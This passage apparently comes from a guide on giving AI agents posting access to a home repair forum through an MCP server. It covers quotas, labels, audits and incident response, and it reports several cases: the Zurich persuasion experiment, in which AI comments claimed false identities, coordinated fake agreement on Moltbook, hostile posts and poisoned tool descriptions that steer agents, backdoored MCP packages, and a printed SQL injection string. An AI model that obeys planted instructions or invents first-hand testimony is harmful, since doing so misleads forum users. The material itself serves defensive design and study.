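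The queue should have its own cap. If each member can have only three proposals waiting, a hijacked agent can't hide a bad reply among 200 good ones. Proposals should also expire after a day or so, before the conversation moves on and the member forgets what they asked for.

The member and the moderator check different things. Only the boiler's owner knows whether they wanted to post the reply, and they can judge whether it reveals too much about their house. They may not know whether its advice about a gas valve is safe, but an experienced moderator may spot the danger.

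### A write policy for the home repair forum

If the first month of read-only access goes well, logged-in members can let their agents save drafts. The operator can then invite perhaps 20 established members to try letting their agents post replies.

| Action | Rule for agents |
|---|---|
| Save a draft | Allowed for logged-in members, who publish the text themselves in a browser |
| Reply to a thread | Allowed for the invited group; the member approves each reply and a moderator releases it |
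| Start a thread | Draft only |
| Edit or delete the member's own posts | Not allowed; the member can do this in a browser |
| Edit or delete other people's posts | Not allowed |
| Send a private message | Not allowed |
| Like posts, flag them or accept answers | Not allowed |
| Change settings, themes or accounts | Not allowed |

Without the ban on likes, a hijacked agent could endorse a hostile post and help it past the forum's filter.

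The trial replies count towards the earlier quotas of five a day per member and 50 a day for all agents combined. After the first 200 proposals, the operator can review what members and moderators rejected. If moderators rejected few, the forum could let replies on harmless subjects such as paint or shelving appear as soon as the member approves them. Replies about gas, wiring and load-bearing walls should still wait for a moderator.

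Members can get around a strict policy by copying an agent's text into the ordinary reply box, where it's hard to tell who wrote it. Many will do this if approval takes two days. The operator should therefore measure how long replies wait, and invite more members only if moderators can usually release a reply on the day its author approves it.

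## Keeping the community's content trustworthy

A reply can pass every check described so far and still make the forum worse. Suppose HomeHelper drafts a reply for a member about which replacement valve fits an old boiler. The member approves it, a moderator releases it and it is within the quota, but the valve belongs to a different model. Nobody has broken a rule, but the next person who searches for help with that boiler finds the wrong answer.

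Permissions and quotas control who can post and how much. They don't show whether an answer is correct, whether five accounts that agree belong to five different people, or whether someone who writes "I fixed mine this way" actually fixed it.

### Errors that take longer to check than to write

Careless answers are harder to recognize than they used to be. In 2026, a moderator of the Swift programming language's forum warned in the discussion *[Pitch] Narrowed Any* that a language model can "launder misinformation". Writers are always tempted to make convincing claims they can't back up, and a model makes this easier. The moderator didn't object to AI help itself, and expected the forum's upcoming policy to allow it for people who take personal responsibility for the result.

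Moderators bear much of the burden. If an agent drafts a reply in ten seconds and a moderator needs three minutes to check it, the home repair forum's 50 agent replies a day take about eight minutes to write and two and a half hours to review.

The open-source project web-platform-tests has separate rules for changes and discussions. Its *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* lets contributors write changes to the project with AI. In discussions, they must keep AI text out of the main body of their posts, label it, and put it in a section that readers can leave folded. This may not have been the reason for the rules, but they fit a difference in how the two are checked, since the project can run code to see whether it works, while a person has to read an argument to find out whether it has any substance.

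### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of these comments, which 33 accounts posted on 1,515 threads.

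The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed people's minds. For each thread they generated sixteen replies, had a model choose the best in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. For some comments, other models first read the target user's earlier posts and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

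The accounts also made up personal identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, another a trauma counselor, and a third a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9 percent of the comments claimed an identity in the first person, and classified 64.7 percent as appealing to personal experience.

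Members of r/changemyview can give an award to a comment that changes their mind. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, according to the researchers' withdrawn draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones by this measure. It would be a mistake to rely on that figure.

The researchers picked each AI comment from sixteen candidates, while the human comments came from whoever chose to reply. An award also records only what someone admitted that day, so it doesn't show what they believed a month later. Even so, the accounts reportedly collected six to twelve awards each.

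Several of the home repair forum's safeguards would not have stopped this. Willison points out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so a person had approved every one. The volume was also low, at 1,532 comments over about four months. That is roughly 13 a day across all accounts, or about one every two and a half days per account. The forum's limits of five replies a day per member and 50 a day for all agents would have allowed all of these comments.

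Willison calls the community well moderated, yet its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them on March 17, after it had ended. The moderators told members on April 26. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The accounts lost access to Reddit, whose chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

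### Moltbook and the counting of agents

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta acquired it in March. Its agents post through the site's own API. The published accounts of Moltbook and of the Zurich experiment don't attribute any of the trouble to an MCP server, so these cases show what agents can do once they can post, but not how well a server with limits would have restricted them.

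Within days of Moltbook's opening, the security company Wiz found a key in the website's code that let anyone read and change the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents but listed only 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. Anyone could register more agents by running a loop. Moltbook also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a single web request.

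Wiz edited an existing post to prove it could. The vulnerability also raised doubts about votes and karma, the site's reputation score, although Wiz didn't report that anyone had tampered with them. Moltbook secured the last of the exposed tables on February 1.

Votes matter more on such a site than they may seem to. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. This isn't evidence of cheating, but it shows how much attention a post can gain by reaching the top. In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they respond strongly to social rewards. A faked vote could therefore influence what agents write next as well as what they read. The home repair forum bans agents from liking posts, and its server should also avoid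 ranking search results by likes alone.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found four accounts producing fake agreement. They wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 percent of the total, nearly all of them on February 5. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their wording varied more than that of ordinary accounts, so a filter for repeated text would have missed them, but comparing posting times exposed them. Li concludes that one person ran all four, though the varied wording could also mean there were several operators.

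Other operations were simpler. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that one message for creating crypto tokens appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. It also found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7 percent of 27,270 agents, but the signs include names that differ only in a number, which is weak evidence by itself.

Li also tried to separate agents running on their own from those that people were steering. Many Moltbook agents wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so Li measured how regularly each account posted. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

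The main test of this method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours after service resumed, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This fits Li's interpretation, but the percentages are rough because scripts can post at random times and people can post on a schedule. Still, they show that Moltbook's "agents" ranged from unattended programs to people typing.

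In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and counted 18.28 percent as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were in the manipulative category, where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often, so the total is probably too high. The count of malicious posts is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed them. They made up 1.48 percent and included attempts to steal credentials and get agents to run commands. Many appeared in ordinary technical discussions.

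10a Labs also found two spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Moltbook made agents solve a puzzle before posting, but a person or a language model could solve it, so it didn't keep people out or slow programs down.

### Mistakes that agents pass to one another

On the home repair forum, an error can spread without an attacker. One agent posts the wrong valve number. A second member's agent finds the reply and repeats it in another thread. A third agent then finds two posts that agree. If it treats agreement as confirmation, each repetition makes the error look better supported.

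In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far one agent could spread a false claim to others. They put six agents in a simulated network where the agents could exchange messages, keep private notes and search a small web. They instructed one agent to promote a false claim. The other five had no such instructions, but published an article supporting the claim whenever they accepted it. The researchers ran the simulation for ten rounds with each of 540 invented claims.

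When asked directly, with no other information, the ten models accepted at most 9.1 percent of the claims. After ten rounds, the share of honest agents that accepted them ranged from 33.7 to 96.0 percent, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom. Claude Opus 5 averaged 39.9 percent and GPT-5.5 50.4 percent. Among the Qwen models, claims about commerce had the highest acceptance rate, at 98.1 percent, which is a concern for forums where people ask which part to buy.

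The test was hard for the agents because every claim concerned something made up. The clean pages on the simulated web never mentioned it, so a search could return support for the claim but no denial. A search would be more likely to find pages contradicting a wrong claim about a well-known boiler, but new and obscure products have the same problem as the made-up ones. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which paid services published many articles online about a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

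Silencing the source did almost nothing. When the researchers removed the dishonest agent after five rounds, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point, because its articles and the other agents' notes remained. They then compared several remedies:

| Remedy | Honest agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
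| "Official" label on the clean background pages | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% |

The figures seem to come from Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models, and others may respond differently. Labels worked poorly because the official pages didn't mention the claim and so gave the agents no reason to doubt it. Telling each agent that this particular claim was false did work.

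If moderators find that the valve number is wrong, they should add a correction to the top of the original reply, and the server should return the two together so that the next agent to read the reply also sees the correction. A correction in a separate thread helps only the agents that happen to find it. The server can't send corrections into members' old conversations.

Requiring independent sources, which is meant to stop copies from passing as confirmation, can also keep out many true claims. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested this with teams of six agents that shared a store of beliefs. One group of rules merged near-duplicates and then required two separate sources. It admitted between 12 and 31 percent of the false claims but only 5 to 13 percent of the true ones. Many true claims have only one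 witness. For example, only one member of a community may have repaired a rare boiler.

A rule based on the type of source behind each claim did better. With this rule, a separate model answering questions from the store gave the false answer in 6 to 9 percent of cases. But the rule works only if the source types are accurate, and agents can declare a false one. When the store held no competing claim, a false belief that had entered it appeared in 97 to 99 percent of answers. The answering model could use only the store, so an agent that can also search the web might do better.

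The home repair forum has an advantage over that shared store, because its server can identify replies made through `create_reply` without relying on the agent to label them. It can leave those replies out of agents' search results until an established member confirms the advice. At the cap of 50 a day, agents would write 18,250 replies a year, a small share of a forum with a million posts. But they could make up most of the search results for a boiler that went on sale last month.

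### LessWrong's rule about testimony

A forum can leave out agents' replies only if it records which posts they wrote, and its readers may want that information too. LessWrong introduced a detailed rule on this in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*.

The old rule required authors who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they couldn't verify, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators admit that the last condition amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new members and very inconsistently on established ones. The new rule allows AI text in posts if the author puts it in a block that names the model.

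| Text | Does it need a block? |
|---|---|
| Written entirely by a model | Yes |
| Written by a person, then substantially edited by a model | Yes |
| Written by a model, then edited by a person | Yes |
| Written by a person, then lightly edited by a model | No |
| Facts or arguments found with a model's help, in the author's own words | No |
| Computer code | No |

LessWrong uses software to score each post for signs of AI writing and automatically rejects posts above a threshold. It lowered the threshold and extended this check to established members, whose posts otherwise appear without review. Text inside a block doesn't count against the author, but a newcomer's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of blocks.

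The reasoning for the rule comes largely from *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay by a member called Tsvi. Tsvi argues that readers care about the thinking behind the words, and that AI text, as of 2025, has none. Tsvi concludes that AI text can't serve the same purpose as a person's writing, and that nobody should share it as if a person had written it.

For the moderators, it is enough that somebody other than the author produced the text, so they don't rely on the claim about what models lack. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a sentence, the author might have to answer that they didn't write it and, on rereading, aren't confident about it. Heavy editing by a model causes the same problem, because it can change a word or a qualification without the author noticing.

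This reasoning applies even more strongly to a home repair forum than to a site for essays. A part number is right or wrong regardless of who posted it, but a post saying "I closed this valve and the pressure held for a week" is evidence only if somebody actually closed the valve.

### The objections and the moderators' replies

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who posts on LessWrong, asked about a borderline case. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose in the style of earlier posts, and then edits the result. The rule, read literally, seemed to require a block around several of Nanda's most popular posts.

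A moderator replied that transcription was a different matter, that light editing means changing a few scattered sentences, and that heavy editing means rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. The four posts Nanda linked were fine, and the detector had scored each one zero. This settled Nanda's question but made the rule harder for everyone else to follow, since Nanda hadn't got that answer from the published text and suggested rewording it. The text's only definition of "substantially" is the footnote "We'll know it when we see it."

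Nanda also proposed letting authors declare that they stand by a post as fully as if they had written every word. The moderators said this was roughly their real standard, but they didn't trust people, including many established members, to apply it. They offered instead to check individual posts before publication. One member's experience supports their caution. This member had also been dictating drafts for a model to clean up and at first noticed no loss. Later the member found the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand, mostly because the dictation had left out too much.

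Another objection was that good mixed writing rarely divides into human parts and AI parts. The moderators agreed that the blocks don't suit such writing well. For now, authors can label a block "LLM+Human", and LessWrong may later show the prompt or how much a person changed the text. More categories would describe the writing better, but authors and readers would have to learn them.

The most common complaint was that readers couldn't see the label on AI text. A labeled block has a small header with the model's name, a mark at the end and a slightly different font. Several readers thought only the first paragraph of the example was AI text, and one nearly accused the announcement of breaking its own rule. The editors of Gwern.net had tried a similar font change for their own insertions and often missed it themselves.

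A moderator replied that this was intentional, because the label is meant for readers who wonder where a passage came from, and a large warning would push authors to hide their use of AI. That risk is real, but a label that most newcomers overlook can't warn them. Another moderator wanted the blocks to look more like quotations. The label also didn't appear for a member who follows the site through an RSS reader. Agents get a clearer label than people do, because the Markdown pages that LessWrong serves to them mark the start and end of each block in plain text.

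Some readers asked why good AI text should need special treatment. In the discussion of the earlier rule, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one commenter replied that people who can't write well usually can't judge writing well either, so the AI posts they submit are worse on average.

### What each measure can verify

LessWrong's block records what the author or agent chose to declare. LessWrong lets the agent supply the model's name and prints "AI Agent" if it doesn't. An agent can also add text to a draft with the ordinary insertion call, which leaves no label, so even AI text that arrives through the site's own interface may go unmarked. Other measures have different gaps:

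| Measure | What the forum can verify | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Author's label on text | The author declared AI help | Anyone who doesn't declare it |
| Server's label on text | The text came through the server | Text that a person pastes into the reply box |
| Label on an account | Someone registered it as an agent's | Agents on ordinary accounts |
| Detection software | The wording resembles AI text | Text that someone has reworked |
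| Reputation requirement | The account has a good record | A record earned with AI text |
| Ban | Nothing by itself | Anyone the moderators can't identify |

Labels on AI accounts put honest operators at a disadvantage if people or software reject posts because of them. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI fact-checker that commented on YouTube from an account openly identified as an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or were identified as a bot's. One person replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview faced no such treatment.

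Gallegos, Shani and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper, cited in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. A label may not stop bad advice from persuading readers, so they still have to check it.

Detection software catches some of the AI-written posts that authors don't declare, but it also flags posts by people who did nothing wrong. Suppose members of the home repair forum publish 500 posts a day, 50 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would flag 40 AI posts and 9 human ones, so 18 percent of its flags would be wrong. If AI wrote only 10 of the 500, the same detector would flag 8 AI posts and about 10 human ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

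The detector can also miss AI use, since Nanda's posts scored zero despite substantial AI help. LessWrong's moderators were content with that because they thought the posts were good, but someone with worse intentions can edit just as thoroughly. The home repair forum should use a detector only to decide which posts a moderator reads first.

A reputation requirement at least slows deception, though the Zurich accounts earned awards for changing minds while deceiving people. A ban on AI content makes it easier for moderators to justify removing a post once they know where it came from. But it also encourages honest members to stop using AI and dishonest ones to hide it, so the forum learns less about AI use than it would by requiring labels.

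### Labels for the home repair forum

The forum's server should add its own label to every reply that comes through `create_reply`, and not leave this to the agent. When another agent later reads the reply, the result could include these fields:

```json
{
  "post_id": 91540,
  "author": "copperpipe",
  "submitted_via": "mcp",
  "declared_model": "not stated",
  "edited_by_member": true,
  "approved_by_member": true,
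  "confirmed_by_established_member": false,
  "correction": null
}
```

The server can record how the text arrived and whether the member changed it on the confirmation page. It can't verify which model wrote the text, so the field is labeled "declared". It also can't verify that a model was involved, because a person can type a reply into an AI application and have it sent word for word.

On the web page, the reply should begin with an ordinary line of text, such as "Drafted with an AI agent and approved by copperpipe". This line will still appear in e-mail notifications and RSS readers, where a change of font would be lost. When another member quotes the reply, the forum's quote function should copy the line too.

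The confirmation page can also protect first-hand accounts, the testimony that matters most on this forum. Before the member presses "Publish", the page could highlight sentences such as "I replaced mine last winter" and ask whether they are true. Honest members will delete any experience the agent made up, and dishonest members who leave one in will have personally vouched for it.

These measures don't mark text that a member copies from an AI application into the ordinary reply box. The forum can add a tick box there for AI help, and more members will use it if ticking it doesn't hide their post or send it to the back of a queue. If a member leaves the box unticked, moderators can still check the reply without proving who wrote it. They can ask the member which boiler they worked on and what the gauge showed afterwards, and take down risky advice if the member can't say how they know it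 works.

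## Checking the server, watching its use and withdrawing access

The home repair forum's labels, quotas and permission checks depend on its MCP server working, and people can break into that server. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz put decoy systems online and recorded attacks on MCP servers and on LiteLLM, which routes requests to AI models. The attacks involved running commands, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency.

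### A break-in through an official server

Mittwald, a German web host, ran its own MCP server that let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. In November 2026 the company disclosed that someone had exploited a flaw in the server and compromised 56 customer projects, as Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*.

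According to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), the attacker first tried the flaw on October 21, then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer. On October 27 the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed on November 4 and switched the server off.

By then the attacker had read session tokens, which prove that a customer has already logged in. Each token gave access to every project that customer could reach, without a password or a second login step. Mittwald revoked all tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, wrote on November 13 that the company still hadn't explained the flaw, so it could have been in Mittwald's own code or in an MCP library.

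A similar break-in would do less damage on the home repair forum, whose server holds no keys for reading or posting. The intruder could still collect members' access tokens as they arrive and use them to propose replies in members' names.

### Faulty code, misleading descriptions and counterfeit packages

An operator who writes careful code can still inherit a flaw from a library. On October 20, 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official TypeScript kit published five security notices. One flaw could send one client's replies to another, and another made servers accept tokens meant for a different service. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *MCP-SDK* that three of the five require operators to change their own code or settings as well as install the update, so automatic updates alone would have left those three open.

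A flaw in the official MCP Python SDK could let a malicious server redirect a login and steal the client's credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it, but the makers of members' AI applications have to install them.

A server with sound code can still mislead an agent through its tool descriptions. Its developer can also change a description after users have approved the tool, which Gaire and colleagues call a "rug pull". When Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients with poisoned descriptions, five ran no static checks on the text before passing it to the model. The operator should therefore review changes to descriptions as carefully as changes to code.

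The third danger is a package that impersonates a genuine one. Postmark sends e-mail for other companies. Someone copied the code of its genuine MCP server and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a catalogue of JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 contained one extra line that sent a hidden copy of every e-mail to the attacker, according to Koi, the security company that found it.

Postmark says the impostor "built trust over 15 versions". ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to September 15, 2025 and the malicious version to September 17. If those dates are right, the versions appeared within about two days, and their number was a very poor sign of a trustworthy package. It would have been better to check whether Postmark had published its server on npm, because it never had.

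The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes fake servers that pose as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and start malware on Windows before the agent makes its first tool call. Asking the user to approve each call would therefore come too late to stop the malware from starting.

### What the July 2026 audit measured

For *Exposed by Design*, the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla looked for MCP servers in eleven places, including certificate records, software catalogues and internet scanners. Padilla sent the candidates an opening message on four days in July 2026, and 640 different servers answered correctly. A testing program then examined 414 of them.

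In one test, Padilla sent the text `' OR 1=1 --` to a tool that searches a collection of documents. The response was much larger than normal because the server had passed the text to its database as part of a command. The home repair forum's `search_topics` tool accepts the same kind of input and could have the same flaw.

After checking findings by hand, Padilla filed 68 vulnerability notices. At the time of the paper, 19 were public and 49 were under a 90-day embargo to give maintainers time to fix the problems. Some of the evidence is indirect. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond when Padilla asked it to fetch a cloud provider's internal address, compared with 0.3 seconds otherwise. This suggests that the server tried the address, but a request that timed out would look much the same as one that succeeded.

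Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8 percent) lacked OAuth, but some of those used fixed tokens or API keys, so not all were open to everyone. The one scan that counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential found 106 out of 464, or 23 percent.

The sample also strongly favours servers without OAuth, because Padilla tested only servers that anyone could reach without logging in and excluded those that answered the opening message with an authentication error. Suppose 500 of 1,000 servers use OAuth, and only 45 of those accept connections without a login, while all 500 of the others do. A test of the servers that accept such connections would cover 545 servers and find that 92 percent lack OAuth, although the true share is half.

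The audit's 91.8 percent figure therefore provides little evidence about whether large platforms' official servers are safe. Stack Overflow's server, for example, would probably have been left out of the sample because it requires a login. Official servers can still be unsafe, as Mittwald's customers found out.

Padilla also found that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21, or 41.6 percent, were gone three days later, and takes this as a sign that people launch servers without a security review. The scans couldn't detect whether anyone had done a review. As the paper suggests, many of the servers may have been temporary tests or programs on laptops, and any server that had started blocking the scanner would also have counted as gone. The most dangerous servers disappeared less often (9 of 41).

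A server that has gone offline can still put people who connected to it at risk. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found that marketplaces had vetted none of 15,465 listed servers, some of which were on expired domains. Anyone who registers one of these domains could receive calls from every agent still set up to use the server.

### Servers that the platform didn't build

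A member of the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism, built an open-source MCP server that searches the forum's posts, filters them by tag or date and retrieves their full text. It's useful for research, and reading public posts puts no member's password at risk. The main dangers are that users run the server's code on their own computers and that its cache could keep a post after the author deletes it.

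Reddit is riskier because agents can also write there. MCPBundles' *Reddit MCP Server* says that Reddit has no official server and that MCPBundles hosts one with more than 36 tools. Users log in through Reddit and choose one of three permission levels. The lowest lets agents only read, the middle one also lets them vote, save and subscribe, and the highest lets them post, send messages and delete.

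Limiting the token itself is a good design, since Reddit can refuse a post from a read-only token even if MCPBundles makes a mistake. But a hosting company that holds many customers' credentials is an attractive target. Ferry's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a configuration bug at a popular MCP hosting service that exposed more than 3,000 servers and put customers' keys at risk. The service fixed the bug quickly.

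| Server | Who holds the credentials | Who updates the code | What the platform sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member-built, on the user's computer | The user, if the server needs any | The member who built it, then each user | Requests to its ordinary interface |
| Hosted by another company | That company | That company | The company's application and the user's account |
| Run by the platform | The platform | The platform | Every tool call |

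If a hosted server misbehaves, the platform can block the company's application, but everyone who uses it loses access. If the agent connects through a program on the user's computer, the platform may not be able to tell the agent from any other visitor.

Developers can also stop maintaining unofficial servers. Glama's *MCP for Flarum* reproduces the documentation of an independent server for the forum software Flarum. The server's developer retired it in October 2026, and its code remains online but will get no security fixes. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that AI coding agents may keep installing such projects because the projects appear in their training data.

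The home repair forum can't prevent members from using unofficial servers, but it can publish the exact address of its own server and say that no other is official. It can also ask developers to identify their programs in each request. The Flarum server identified itself by default, and its documentation warned users not to imitate a browser, because nobody could then allow or audit the traffic.

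### Running the version that someone reviewed

Discourse's quick-start command fetches `@discourse/mcp@latest`, so a user may get new code the next time the program starts. Replacing `@latest` with `@0.3.1` pins the version of the main package, but not necessarily the versions of the packages it depends on.

According to Zorz (2026) in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, James Lagermann of Corelight, a security company, found that one server fixed at a single release had run with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed, including the one for cryptography. The launcher had not used the project's lock file, which lists the exact packages and a digest of each.

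Corelight then installed five servers once from their lock files and started them directly. Their package lists never changed over two weeks and 457 starts. The test was run in one company's lab, but for 23 of the 35 servers Corelight reviewed, the recommended installation could fetch new packages in the same way.

The home repair forum should do what Corelight did. Someone other than the author reviews the code, the tool descriptions and the lock file, and the operator installs exactly that version. The server needs to contact only the forum, the authorization server and the program that publishes replies, so a firewall can block every other outgoing connection. (This wouldn't stop every backdoor. The one in `postmark-mcp` sent its copies through the e-mail service that the package was supposed to use.)

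Frozen code goes out of date, however. On the day Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already behind the versions the launcher would have fetched. The operator therefore has to check for security notices every day and repeat the review for each update. A forum with nobody to do this is probably better off with a hosted service, or with no MCP server.

### Testing what each caller can reach

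Before launch, the operator puts a made-up word in a staff topic, another in a private message and a third in a deleted post. Test accounts then try to find these words by searching, requesting topics by number, following links and opening posts that quote them. The server fails the test if any of the words appears in a result.

| Caller | What should work | What must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody logged in | Nothing | Every tool call |
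| New member | Searching and reading public threads | Staff topics, private messages, posting |
| Member invited to post | The same, plus proposing a reply | Seeing another member's drafts or proposals |
| Moderator | The same as a new member | Staff topics and the moderation queue |
| Suspended member with an unexpired token | Nothing | Every tool call |
| Member with a token for the gardening forum's server | Nothing | Every tool call |

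The last row would expose one of the TypeScript kit's flaws. Two accounts should also repeatedly make different calls at the same moment to check for mixed-up replies.

Data saved before the launch needs a separate test. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55608* describes a flaw in n8n-MCP, a server for automation software, that could let one customer read or delete backups made when the server had a single user. On the forum, the equivalent might be drafts the operator saved before adding logins. GitHub's filter defects are a reason to repeat all these tests after every update.

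The operator should also test how members' AI applications react to a hostile post. On a private copy of the forum, the operator can publish a post with a harmless instruction to search for "purple gasket 7731". If an agent obeys, the search appears on the test server. If agents ignore the instruction in all 300 trials, the true rate of obeying it could still be about 1 percent. If they obey it a few times, that is a good reason to delay letting agents post.

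The first read-only month can start with 20 volunteers. With a limit of 100 calls a day each, they can make at most 2,000 calls a day in total, which is few enough for one person to look into every refusal.

### Logs that don't become a second leak

After a mistake or a break-in, the operator has to work out who received what. The log can answer this without storing any posts:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:08:12Z",
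  "member_id": 20417,
  "token_id": "t-5582",
  "claimed_client": "HomeHelper 3.2",
  "tool": "read_topic",
  "post_ids": [88210, 88213],
  "result": "ok",
  "server_version": "1.4.2"
}
```

The `token_id` is only a record number, so a thief can't log in with it. The post numbers show which text the agent received. The log leaves out search words because they can reveal as much about a member's house as a post can. Their absence makes some investigations harder.

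According to Glama, Discourse's program similarly never logs the content of the forum's responses, because administrative ones may contain sensitive data. Its most detailed logging setting records the addresses of requests, which can include search words, so users should turn it on only when looking for a fault.

Even without text, the log shows what each member's agent read, so few people should have access to it and the operator should delete old entries. Keeping entries for ninety days seems reasonable. Mittwald discovered its intruder two weeks after the first test of the flaw, so a log that went back only one week would not have included that test.

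### Alarms

| Alarm | What it may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A result contains one of the made-up words | A permission check has failed | The server stops itself |
| The code or tool list differs from the reviewed version | Someone has changed the server | The server stops itself |
| One account requests 20 nonexistent topics in an hour | Someone is looking for hidden topics | Pause that account's agents |
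| Three accounts propose the same new link in a day | A hostile post is steering agents | Pause posting for all agents |
| One account reads its full quota three days in a row | Someone is copying the forum | Ask the member |

The first two alarms act automatically because an intruder can work quickly. Mittwald found that some of its attacker's steps were only seconds apart. The company took this as a sign that the attacker used AI tools, though Martin notes that ordinary scripts are fast too.

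The other thresholds are guesses, which the operator should adjust during the trial. If 1,000 members use agents every day and an alarm wrongly flags one in 1,000, moderators get one false alarm a day. If it wrongly flags one in 100, they get ten a day and will soon stop checking them. An attacker who imitates ordinary members, as Mittwald's did, may never trigger the last three alarms.

### Switching off one agent

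If the boiler owner's HomeHelper starts behaving strangely, the operator can revoke its tokens without affecting the owner's browser login or other applications, because the authorization server gives each application its own tokens. The operator also has to revoke any refresh token, which HomeHelper could use to get new access tokens without the owner approving access again. The operator then cancels HomeHelper's waiting proposals.

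HomeHelper could ask for access again, and the owner might approve it out of habit, so the forum needs a setting that pauses one application for one member until a moderator ends the pause. If the owner also runs Discourse's program at home, that program has a separate User API key, which someone has to revoke too.

Revocation may not take effect at once. If the server saves time by checking each token only every five minutes, HomeHelper could keep making calls for up to five minutes after its token is revoked. It could make up to 60 calls in that time, 10 from a full bucket and 50 from refills. The server should check for revoked tokens on every call, and the operator should rehearse the whole procedure with a volunteer before launch.

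### One incident from alarm to restored service

Suppose the posting trial has gone well, and agents' replies about paint and shelving now appear as soon as the member approves them. An attacker posts in a thread about varnishing shelves, telling AI assistants to recommend a varnish from a fake shop. Nobody complains within 24 hours, so the server starts showing the post to agents.

| Time | What happens |
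|---|---|
| Wednesday, 9:10 | A third member's agent proposes a reply with the same unfamiliar link, which sets off the alarm |
| 9:15 | A moderator turns off `create_reply` for everyone and freezes the waiting proposals |
| 9:30 | The operator saves copies of the logs and the suspicious replies |
| 9:50 | The logs show that all three agents had read the same post; a moderator hides it and suspends its author |
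| 10:20 | The operator revokes the three agents' tokens and writes to their owners |
| 11:00 | Moderators start removing the replies |
| Thursday | The operator changes the rules and repeats the tests |
| Friday | Five members' agents may post again |
| Two weeks later | Posting reopens for the whole trial group |

The moderator pauses posting by agents before anyone understands the cause. Members lose little, because they can still write replies in a browser and their agents can still search.

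The operator must then find out whether attackers hijacked the agents or stole the accounts. If the owners remember approving the replies, hijacking is more likely. An owner who doesn't remember should change their password, log out everywhere and remove every key and application they don't recognize. Mittwald gave its customers similar advice about keys and remote logins. An intruder may have added these, and they can keep working after the stolen token is gone.

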